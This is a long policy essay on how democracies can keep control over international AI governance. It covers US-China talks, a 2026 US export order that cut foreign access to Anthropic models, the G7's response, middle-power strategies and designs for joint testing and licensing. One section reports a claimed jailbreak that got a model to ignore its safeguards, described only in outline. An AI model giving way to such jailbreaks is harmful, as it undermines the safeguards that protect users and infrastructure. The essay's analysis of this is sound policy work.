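Others want more from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants an agreement to constrain China's AI development and, to a small extent, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The one earlier attempt at talks between the two countries, in Geneva in 2024, gives some support to the modest approach. The Americans sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into trade disputes.

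If the UN panel's figures are right, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A useful exchange of best practices between their governments could do more for safety than another declaration with 91 signatories, but voters would have less say in it. Congress would not have to approve the exchange, China has no free elections, and people in countries such as Japan or Germany would learn only what the two governments decided to tell them.

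### Where parliaments and campaigners come in

Only the convention requires anything like approval by elected bodies. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026, and most other signatories will need some form of parliamentary approval. Ministers and officials agreed on the summit declarations, the Hiroshima code and the network's guidance without a vote in any legislature. The lack of a vote is easier to defend for guidance on test settings than for a promise to decide which risks are intolerable.

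Parliaments have had little influence on what these bodies discuss. The Council of Europe has an assembly of legislators from its members' national parliaments. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists a resolution on AI that the assembly, enlarged for the debate, adopted in October 2026. The assembly called for a human-centred transition that protects workers, but governments do not have to follow the resolution.

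Campaign groups can attend most meetings, but they are seldom present when officials write the text. They attended the convention's negotiations as observers, but Euractiv reported in January 2023 that governments had moved the drafting into a group that excluded them, at the request of the United States. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds the same pattern more widely: many groups take part in AI diplomacy, but states control the agenda, the negotiations and what happens afterwards. State control is partly good for democratic control, since voters can dismiss some governments but not a company or a charity. However, companies are gaining influence. A commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026 gives senior executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft seats alongside heads of state.

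None of the five bodies can punish anyone. The convention will require parties to report on what they have done, but it has no court where citizens can bring complaints. Leaving is easy, mostly because members have so few obligations. A party to the convention can withdraw with about three months' notice. But an EU country's parliament cannot withdraw the country from the convention, because the party is the EU itself, not its member states.

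Several bodies have at least recognised that AI can damage public debate. The Hiroshima code lists threats to democratic values, including disinformation, among the risks developers should consider. The UN panel's report has a section on human rights, information and democracy. Switzerland warned of disinformation and weakened institutions when it spoke in Geneva for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that promotes human rights online.

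The convention goes furthest, requiring parties to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, and to seek public discussion of important questions about AI. These duties cover subtler harms than fake videos, but each party decides how to meet them. The EU implements them through the AI Act's existing rules on labels and manipulation, and its postponed rules on systems meant to influence elections.

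## What did allies do when Washington cut off access to American models?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using its two newest models, including citizens of America's closest allies. Allied governments asked for exemptions and talked about building their own AI. They had no legal way to reverse the order, which Washington lifted after 18 days.

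### Eighteen days in June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only selected users could access it.

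Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order to Amodei in a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them domestically, and would face penalties if it disobeyed. That night the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, without trying to sort customers by nationality, but its other models stayed available.

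The letter did not explain the danger in detail. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or gotten it to ignore its safeguards. The official said the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The government now wanted the models locked down until it had strengthened its own computer systems, which might take a few weeks.

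Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model.

Washington first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards by then. The company also said it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, and would work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft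 on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

### How good was the security case?

The government had a reasonable argument for acting fast. If a model can find ways into a bank's computers and its safeguards fail, attackers would have two weeks to use it during a two-week public consultation. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a model's dangerous abilities in general. And if the official's account is right, the government tried a private request first.

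Nationality was a poor way to decide who could use the models, though. An American criminal could have kept his access under the order, while a security team at a hospital in Lyon would have lost it. The Commerce Department probably singled out foreigners because export law was the legal authority it had. Congress had passed no law that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model at home.

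Outsiders cannot tell how serious the jailbreak was, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic was defending its own product while preparing to go public. The company's willingness to add safeguards suggests there was something to improve, but it also had strong commercial reasons to settle.

Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. British users still lost access under the order, along with everyone else. Some users got Mythos back in late June, but all of them were American.

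### What the law allowed

The order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Three features of those rules made it possible:

1. They cover technology as well as physical goods.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
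3. The department can write to a single company and require a licence immediately, without first asking the public for comments.

Just Security notes that officials had regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the June letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis at the time. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited the 2018 law's section on interim controls for emerging technologies.

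An essay for the Harvard Law Review questions whether export law covers access to models over the internet. Users receive a model's answers, but the model stays on the company's computers. The department could have treated each answer as an export. Instead, its letter put the licence requirement on the models, without specifying which answers were controlled. The department has also said that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it.

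Anthropic would have struggled to use these arguments in court. The 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the general statute people use to sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and a full case would have taken much longer than 18 days.

Congress could do little in that time either. On June 18 a bipartisan group of members wrote to Lutnick asking for the legal and technical basis of the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. To overturn it, Congress would have needed to pass a new law, which Trump could have vetoed. The order had some democratic authority, because Congress wrote the export law and voters elected the president. But Congress passed that law four years before ChatGPT appeared, and had never voted on whether it should let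 an official cut off access to a chatbot.

Some of the order's strongest critics wanted more regulation. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is set out in law, transparent and grounded in technical facts. Cameron Kerry, acting commerce secretary in 2013, asks Congress to create a formal review of frontier models. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) also urges Washington, which caught its allies by surprise in June, to work with them through the G7 and the network of testing institutes.

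### Three days later, a summit

G7 leaders met at Évian, in the French Alps, from June 15 to 17. At the opening dinner, delegates raised with the Americans, mainly Lutnick, the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. These partners could be countries or companies. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) attributes this account to three diplomats.

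Europeans had wanted better access even before the ban. Anthropic had not offered Mythos to any European bank, although experts feared the model could help people attack banks. The EU was seeking access so it could study the model. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that allies needed Mythos to protect energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

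On the last day, the leaders had lunch with AI executives. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) notes that this was only the second formal session between leaders and business people at a summit in the G7's 52 years, after a meeting with internet companies in 2011. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes the executives as "quasi-diplomatic players". They came from every G7 country and India, so the French company Mistral attended alongside the American developers.

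At this closed lunch, Amodei and Hassabis called for an American-led coalition, five days after Washington had cut allies off from Amodei's own products. Canada agreed anyway, according to Constantin, whose account traces back to two anonymous CNBC sources. News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that Commission President von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. She also argued that America benefits when Europeans have the best models, because the two financial systems are connected.

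The formal result was modest. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities with supervisors, banks and technology companies, and ask a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information. The paragraph does not mention trusted partners or the ban. In a passage on energy, all seven leaders call on countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions".

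The leaders also agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). By Kirton's calculation, G7 members have kept about 74% of their earlier commitments on AI and quantum computing, but promises to hold further discussions are easy to keep.

### What became of the trusted partners

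Macron said after the summit that he expected progress within weeks. In mid-July, Bitter still described the partner programme only as a reported initiative. By then Washington had lifted the ban, which removed the most urgent reason for the programme. There is no public sign that the United States has since named any partners or published criteria for choosing them.

The idea could return with the next ban, and it would help allies less than its name suggests. Al Majalla argues that it would rank them, giving some broad access, others limited access and some none. Each partner would also have to accept American conditions on how it used the models. If access depended on a licence, Washington could revoke it as quickly as it sent the June letter. An allied government might then hesitate to criticise American policy on an unrelated subject, and its voters would have no way of knowing why.

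The scheme has advantages for Washington because it would let allies find flaws in their own systems without opening the models to everyone, and a small group of known users is easier to monitor. A published version with clear criteria and a notice period would be much better for allies than the uncertainty they have now.

### Looking for partners elsewhere

Middle powers, influential states without a leading frontier developer, had begun protecting themselves before the ban. Canada and Germany formed a "Sovereign Tech Alliance" earlier in 2026, which led the Canadian developer Cohere to announce in April that it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026). In the ten days before the order, the European Commission proposed laws to support European chips and cloud computing, Canada published a national AI strategy, and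 the EU announced closer cooperation with South Korea and a digital partnership with Brazil.

The ban therefore made these plans more urgent but did not start them. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called it "another wake-up call". Kerry reports that about 46 countries are putting public money into some 135 national AI projects. He compares the ban with events in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance and Europeans began looking for alternatives to American companies. President Barack Obama later added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust remained, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. If Kerry's comparison holds, lifting the ban after 18 days will not have restored allies' trust.

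Europe's partnerships have so far done little to reduce its reliance on the United States. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) examines European cooperation on AI with twelve countries and concludes that the United States is both Europe's main partner and its largest potential weakness. Foreign investors finance most of Europe's new AI data centres, and Americans provide the largest share. Nearly every AI infrastructure project uses Nvidia chips. An EU country's control over such a data centre depends on the terms its own government negotiated.

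### A plan to pool resources

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for joint action. It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Japan, South Korea and Europe would share whatever needs great scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing. Countries and companies would keep control of what they built on top. The group would concentrate on industrial AI and systems such as power grids and hospitals, rather than try to match the best American chatbots. Buyers in these areas care who operates the technology as well as how capable it is.

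Noetra, a Japanese project for robotics and industry with 44 investors, is a natural starting point for the plan. But it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could delay it too. Money is another problem. In July the EU opened a tender for up to seven large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, and it hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The total of €30 billion is about 5% of the $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone.

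The Brookings proposal would therefore rely heavily on governments as customers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so steering 0.5% of that towards joint AI projects would match the €10 billion. Firm orders would let companies borrow and invest before a large private market existed, as airlines' early orders did for Airbus.

This solution would weaken democratic control. Brookings favours public purchasing partly because it needs no new EU taxes, joint borrowing or national ratification, all of which would give parliaments a vote. Legislatures have approved the budgets, but probably not with a multinational AI programme in mind. The plan also calls for binding long-term commitments, supermajority votes on major spending, and technical decisions by professionals. A newly elected government could find part of its budget already committed to projects it opposes.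 Members would still have the right to run their own projects and to work with American or Chinese companies.

Other proposals are cheaper. In February, the British think tank Chatham House suggested that middle powers work with leading laboratories on smaller models that cost less to train and run. It also pointed to the United Arab Emirates, which aligned itself closely with the United States and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a large American data-centre project. Siyi Liu, a researcher at Cambridge, favours small groups of trusted countries with complementary strengths and considers full independence unattainable (Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

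Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) considers whether Britain could organise such a group. Middle powers cannot establish global safeguards against losing control of AI by themselves. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek these safeguards, but needs the support of the United States and China.

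### Leicht's objection

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers have misjudged what they can achieve. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, summarise his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The EU's AI Act was the leading attempt to regulate frontier developers from outside, and it has faltered through delays and political pressure.
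2. International agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.
3. Rules that reached foreign technology companies used to work because few politicians paid attention to them, and that is no longer true of AI.
4. Countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption but receive few of its gains, and trying to become self-sufficient may leave them on a "permanent periphery".

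He concludes that these countries should concentrate on governing how people use AI.

The June order is good evidence for the second step, since no European law or G7 commitment restrained Lutnick and the allies' main response was to ask him for an exemption. The first step looks weaker, because the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule in August, though it has yet to fine anyone. Leicht's conclusion also leaves a gap, because even excellent rules for how a hospital uses an American model don't help if Washington withdraws it.

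Schwab and colleagues provide data on what middle powers have done. They searched the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and the EU for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had imposed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

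The rules also tend to apply late. Bans on what people do with AI outnumber bans on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so authorities often have to wait for someone to misuse a model before they can step in. Almost all the testing bodies lack the power to act on what they find. A government could discover that an American model was dangerous and have no legal way to keep it off its own market.

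These counts come from a working paper that leaves out defence and national security, and they weigh minor and major clauses equally. They also understate how fast countries such as Kenya and Nigeria are moving, as both are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. Still, the results fit Leicht's view that states write about frontier AI much more than they govern it. Schwab and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that governments can close many of these gaps through their own parliaments without waiting for an international agreement.

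Researchers disagree about whether stricter national rules would change the models. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for its European customers. They also cite the reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. This reply is more plausible for a safeguard that a developer trains into a model than for a risk assessment. In either case, a safety rule does not oblige anyone to keep supplying the model.

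### What an ally's voters can control

A German voter in June 2026 could vote out her government, her parliament could question its ministers, and German courts could review what they did. None of these institutions had any authority over the US Commerce Department. If her doctor's office had relied on Fable 5, she could have held responsible only whoever in Germany had decided to depend on it.

Several kinds of backup could reduce that dependence, but each protects against different American decisions.

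| If Washington restricts | A second American supplier | An open-weight model already downloaded | A model trained by middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| one company's models, as in June | still works | still works | still works |
| all American frontier models | stops working | still works | still works |
| sales of new chips | still works | works on existing chips | works, but a successor is harder to train |

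A downloaded model offers a lot of protection, since nobody can switch it off from abroad, and it takes little money. Most hospitals and ministries could live with open-weight models' lag of about four months, but a team defending a power grid against attackers with newer models might not. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a security service may not want them in a power grid.

Allies have some leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply equipment, materials and memory that American companies need to get advanced chips. Brookings advises them not to use this as a threat, since it would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Withholding these supplies would also work slowly, because a factory can keep running for some time on the machines and stocks it already has, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours.

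A parliament could begin reducing the risk without a joint computing programme. It could require every ministry that relies on a foreign model to show once a year that it can move its essential work to another supplier within a week. That ability would have been enough for most users in June, when two models became unavailable but competing models kept running.

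## Which forms of coordination would keep democratic control?

A ministry that can switch suppliers within a week is protected against an American ban, but not against a dangerous model released by someone else. Many governments want joint rules to address that risk. On September 22, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also suggested a new international body to set standards, check compliance and convene governments when AI reaches agreed levels of ability. Germany, Canada and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. The same day, Canada's AI minister said he had discussed an AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he’s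 working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

Nobody has settled how such a body would work. Most proposals resemble one of four designs: a loose network of regulators, national licences that other countries recognise, a joint project to build advanced AI, or a treaty open to rivals. Some plans, such as Amodei's coalition, mix them.

### A loose network of regulators

Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model for coordinating on AI. The internet has no central governing body, and a loose set of organisations agrees on its technical rules with little government involvement. One of them, the nonprofit ICANN, manages domain names. A US agency originally appointed ICANN's board, which now answers to "the stakeholders of the internet". In an AI version, testing institutes, regulators, standards committees and expert panels would each handle the part of the problem they know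 best. The existing network of testing institutes is one piece of such a system.

Each committee in the network would reach its own agreements, usually by consensus, and each government would choose which ones to adopt. Nobody would decide for the whole network. Each country would still carry out its own inspections, and a government could leave by no longer taking part.

The main advantages are speed and redundancy. If one institute misses a danger or one government loses interest, the others carry on. Kerry and colleagues point out that the G7's code of conduct, the American companies' promises to Biden and the Bletchley declaration all followed quickly after ChatGPT. They also acknowledge that AI raises much broader political questions than domain names do, and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet after it was built.

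ICANN is a poor model for democratic control because its "stakeholders" are in practice the people with the time and money to take part. If such a body adopts a standard that voters dislike, they cannot vote out the people responsible.

### National licences that count abroad

Under this design, each country passes a law that requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. The countries agree on common tests and accept one another's results. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that an international agreement only harmonises these controls, while national authorities enforce them under domestic law. So each parliament votes on its own law, each regulator makes its own decisions and inspections, and a country can stop recognising other countries' test results without giving up its own licensing.

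Regulators need a reason to trust foreign testers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests using the international accreditation networks that already support mutual recognition of certificates for other products, though these would have to expand to cover AI. The governments and companies that signed November's Paris declaration also promised compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

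The largest gap is that the United States has no licence for other countries to recognise. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that signed September's voluntary accord have since agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A German regulator could treat an auditor's findings as evidence, but no American official would have to act if the findings were bad. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call for legislation with rules international in scope, which could fill the gap.

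The companies have offered a weaker form of coordination, a forum that would set global standards for advanced models, possibly under American leadership. Altman proposed it at the G7 lunch in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that the G7 should accept the offer, but that governments and civil society should help write the standards and companies should have to follow them. He is mostly concerned with market conduct, such as whether independent developers can get computing power, but his argument about enforcement applies equally to safety tests.

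Wheeler's best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. Governments comply with its rules, even though they are not a treaty, because banks avoid dealing with countries on its blacklist. An AI version could work similarly if ministries and insurers refused uncertified models. But the precedent is less encouraging for democracy, because about 40 members write rules that more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow, and many of their parliaments had little choice about passing the necessary laws.

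### A joint project

Some researchers want democracies to build frontier models together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies, led by the United States. One of his reasons is cost. He expects a single training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computing centre about ten times more. This argument is weaker now because American companies spend on that scale without such a partnership. His other reasons are that allies could restrain a reckless American decision, and that China would fear a surprise attack less if several governments had to know about it.

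Belfield considers three voting rules. The table applies them to an invented project in which the United States pays 60% of the cost and five allies pay 8% each.

| Voting rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | all six together | any one member |
| One state, one vote | any four members | any three members |
| Votes in proportion to funding | the United States alone | the United States alone |

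He expects Washington to reject all three formal systems because they risk deadlock or an American defeat. He thinks it more likely that the United States would make the decisions and its allies would be free to object or withdraw. The computing centres would be on American soil, guarded by American security services.

Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners' contributions determine how much technology and work they get. But the leader can still remove a partner that contributes. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkey had paid into the programme and made parts for the aircraft. Allies that supply chip-making equipment would be harder to replace, though Japan and South Korea also depend on America for defence.

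Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. One aim is to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Votes would depend on investment, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need allies with another 15% or so of the votes. Intelsat's history is mildly encouraging, because the American share began at 61% and the members later capped any single country's vote at 40%.

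The plan also relies on the project having a monopoly on AGI. A monopoly would end the race among the project's members but remove the independent laboratories that Bengio wants in case one fails. A companion piece, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, does not claim that a joint project is the right approach.

### A treaty open to rivals

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty that any country could join. It would start with shared principles, and states would then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. The safety protocol, published as a proposal by the Canadian think tank CIGI, would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world:

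- Negligible risk: no common rules.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need licences, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may build it until adequate safety methods exist.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a council of governments that would set the thresholds and decide on enforcement, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would accredit national testers and monitor countries' compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. They want decisions to be "legitimate and globally representative", but they do not specify how the council would vote.

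Another draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is more specific but much less representative. Its executive council would initially consist of only the United States and China, acting by consensus, so every other democracy would start without a seat. The council would approve "challenge inspections" of suspected violations. If the consensus rule applied to those approvals too, either country could veto an inspection of itself.

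Rivals have managed inspections before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how American and Soviet experts jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions in 1988, and how the organisation behind the nuclear test ban has built more than 330 monitoring facilities. AI would be harder to monitor than underground explosions, which shake the earth, because a forbidden training run can look much like ordinary work in a data centre. China, which has started its own AI organisation, may also see little reason to join someone else's treaty.

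### The designs against the four tests

The ratings below are judgements about each design in its most likely form, before any extra safeguards.

| | Loose network | Recognised licences | US-led joint project | Open treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Weak: agencies can agree without a vote | Strong: each parliament passes its own law | Mixed: parliaments approve money, but Washington decides what to build | Mixed: parliaments ratify, but the council can later move thresholds |
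| Informed debate | Mixed: much guidance is public, but few people follow it | Mixed: the law is public, some tests are not | Weak: strict security hides most decisions | Mixed: states negotiate openly, then experts apply complex rules |
| Oversight with sanctions | Weak: no one answers for the whole | Strong: courts and parliaments can correct their regulator | Weak: allies cannot punish American officials | Mixed: states can bring disputes, but voters cannot remove the council |
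| Amending or leaving | Strong: each state can ignore an agreement | Strong: each state keeps its own licences | Weak: a member that leaves may lose the model | Mixed: one state cannot amend it, and leaving may bring sanctions |
| Containing the dangers | Weak: members share warnings but cannot stop a release | Moderate: members can block sales, but not development elsewhere | Moderate: it controls its own models but may provoke a race | Potentially strong: it could cover all major developers, if they join |

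Recognised licences leave voters with the most control, but they contain the dangers well only if the United States takes part. The open treaty could contain the dangers best but is probably the hardest to agree on. Governments can also combine these designs. For example, Cass-Beggs and colleagues use national licences for the second tier of their proposal, and Belfield treats licensing as a step towards the other institutions.

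### One model, two test results

Suppose country A's institute finds that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, while country B's finds that it would not. Both institutes may be competent, but A's testers may have given the model more attempts or better biological software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that safety evidence is hard to verify or reproduce without standard evaluation methods.

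In a loose network, the institutes would compare their methods and perhaps publish both results. Country A could ban the model if its own law allowed, and Country B could let people buy it. Voters in each country would know which government to blame. But someone in Country B could use the model to make a pathogen that kills people in Country A.

Under recognised licences, B's approval would normally count in A, so A would need a clause allowing it to refuse. Aviation has a similar arrangement. European regulators usually rely heavily on American certification of American aircraft, but after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, they grounded it a day before the Americans did and let it fly again about ten weeks after them. A's regulator could keep an AI model out in the same way, but this would protect A much less than the grounding protected European airspace.

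In a US-led joint project, the US government would decide whether to release the model. Country A's government could object and might persuade the US to delay the release. If the US went ahead, A could leave the project, but leaving would not make the model less dangerous.

The open treaty would favour caution, because Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the most conservative estimates to guide decisions when scientists disagree about a risk. The model would probably move to the joint laboratory or be stopped altogether, unless B persuaded the scientific commission or the adjudicator that A's test was flawed. People in B could lose a useful model that their own institute had approved because of a test in A, where they cannot vote.

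The rule for combining countries' test results matters a great deal. Suppose three countries each run a test that wrongly fails 5% of harmless models and wrongly passes 20% of dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One country tests | 5% | 20% |
| Three test, and one failure blocks the model everywhere | 14% | 1% |
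| Three test, and two failures block it everywhere | 1% | 10% |
| Three test, and one pass admits it everywhere | almost none | 49% |

The last row shows the danger of careless mutual recognition. A developer whose model failed in A could try B and then C, and would have almost an even chance of getting a dangerous model through. Countries that recognise one another's passes should therefore recognise failures too, and make developers disclose every attempt.

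Letting one failure block a model permanently would also keep out many harmless models. With ten countries testing, about 40% of harmless models would fail somewhere. A sensible compromise would be to block the model everywhere for 30 days after one failure while A and B repeat the test together. After that, B's legislature or a body it had authorised would have to decide whether to keep the block.

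### What the safeguards would cost

Parliamentary ratification makes it hard to claim that nobody voted for an agreement, but it can take decades. President Bill Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, the Senate rejected it three years later, and it has still not entered into force. Its signatories built the network to monitor nuclear tests without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Governments could start sharing AI test results while their parliaments debate whether to give anyone the power to block models.

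Cleared legislators can examine secret tests without publishing them. The US Congress has long used intelligence committees to oversee secret programs, but these have a serious weakness: members may be unable to tell the public about a problem they find. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how officials were interpreting the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after September 11. He could not legally explain why. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting nearly everyone's phone records. A committee that examines AI tests should therefore have the power to publish a summary or withhold funding. Each additional person with access makes a leak somewhat more likely, though a dozen legislators would be few compared with the testers and company staff who already know.

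A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, helped to change the phone programme. Congress had renewed parts of the Patriot Act several times with little change, but when they came up again in 2015, it ended the bulk collection of phone records. So an expiry date is most useful when legislators have learned something since the last vote. It does not slow down the first decision, but partners cannot plan far ahead if one parliament may let the arrangement lapse.

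Regulators could also publish their reasons. The European Medicines Agency publishes its assessment when it approves or refuses a drug, after removing commercially confidential information. An AI regulator could report the type of danger, the test's error rate and any dissent among the experts, but would have to withhold the dangerous test questions and answers. Attackers may still learn from a careful summary which model is worth stealing. Writing the summary would take days or weeks, so if the regulator had to block a model urgently, it could publish the summary afterwards.

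Court review takes longer. The United Nations listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism in 2001. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that Europe could not freeze his assets without giving him a proper chance to answer the evidence. The UN then created an ombudsperson to review listings, and removed his name in 2012. The courts improved an international system, but no AI company could wait 11 years. A special court could decide within weeks if its judges, and a lawyer acting for the developer, had clearance to see the evidence, but they too would have to keep it secret.

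A guaranteed right to leave keeps voters from being locked into an agreement, but it can also help a country that never intended to keep its promises. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement could let a departing member stop paying and participating but still require it to protect any model weights it had received. In a joint project, the departing country should also keep access to the model for a year or two so that its hospitals have time to switch, though this would require the remaining members to trust a former partner with sensitive technology.

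These safeguards would help some designs more than others. Publishing the reasons for decisions would help most in a loose network, where hardly anyone knows who agreed to what. A joint project would need security-cleared legislators from every member country, not just the United States, and the US government may well refuse. Court review would help most under an open treaty, because no electorate could remove the treaty's council.

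### The case for less control in an emergency

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive in a security emergency, because it has more information, can keep secrets and acts faster. They were writing about terrorism, but AI strengthens their argument in one respect, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

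Blocking a model would also cost far less than a pandemic. Suppose a month's block would cost $500 million and a pandemic $10 trillion. On money alone, the block is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the pandemic. No court or parliament could establish such a small probability in a week. If officials had to wait for proof, they would nearly always act too late.

This is a good argument for letting an official block a model quickly, but a much weaker one for letting that official decide how long the block lasts, because the same calculation could justify blocking almost any capable model forever. Somebody else has to check whether the chance is really 1 in 20,000 or closer to 1 in 20 million. Secrecy makes mistakes in such estimates more likely. Belfield notes that it contributed to Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly feared that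 the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. He recommends strong whistleblower protections and robust oversight by Congress and the courts.

Democracies can also write emergency rules in advance. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that preparing institutions early makes ill-considered measures in a crisis less likely. Such rules can become stricter the longer an emergency lasts, as they do in South Africa's constitution. A state of emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. An ordinary majority can extend it once, for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60% of the members.

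A similar rule would suit a temporary block on a model, because officials can lift the block if it proves mistaken. Irreversible steps, such as handing over a dangerous model's weights, should need approval first, if necessary from a small committee of legislators with security clearances that can meet within a day.

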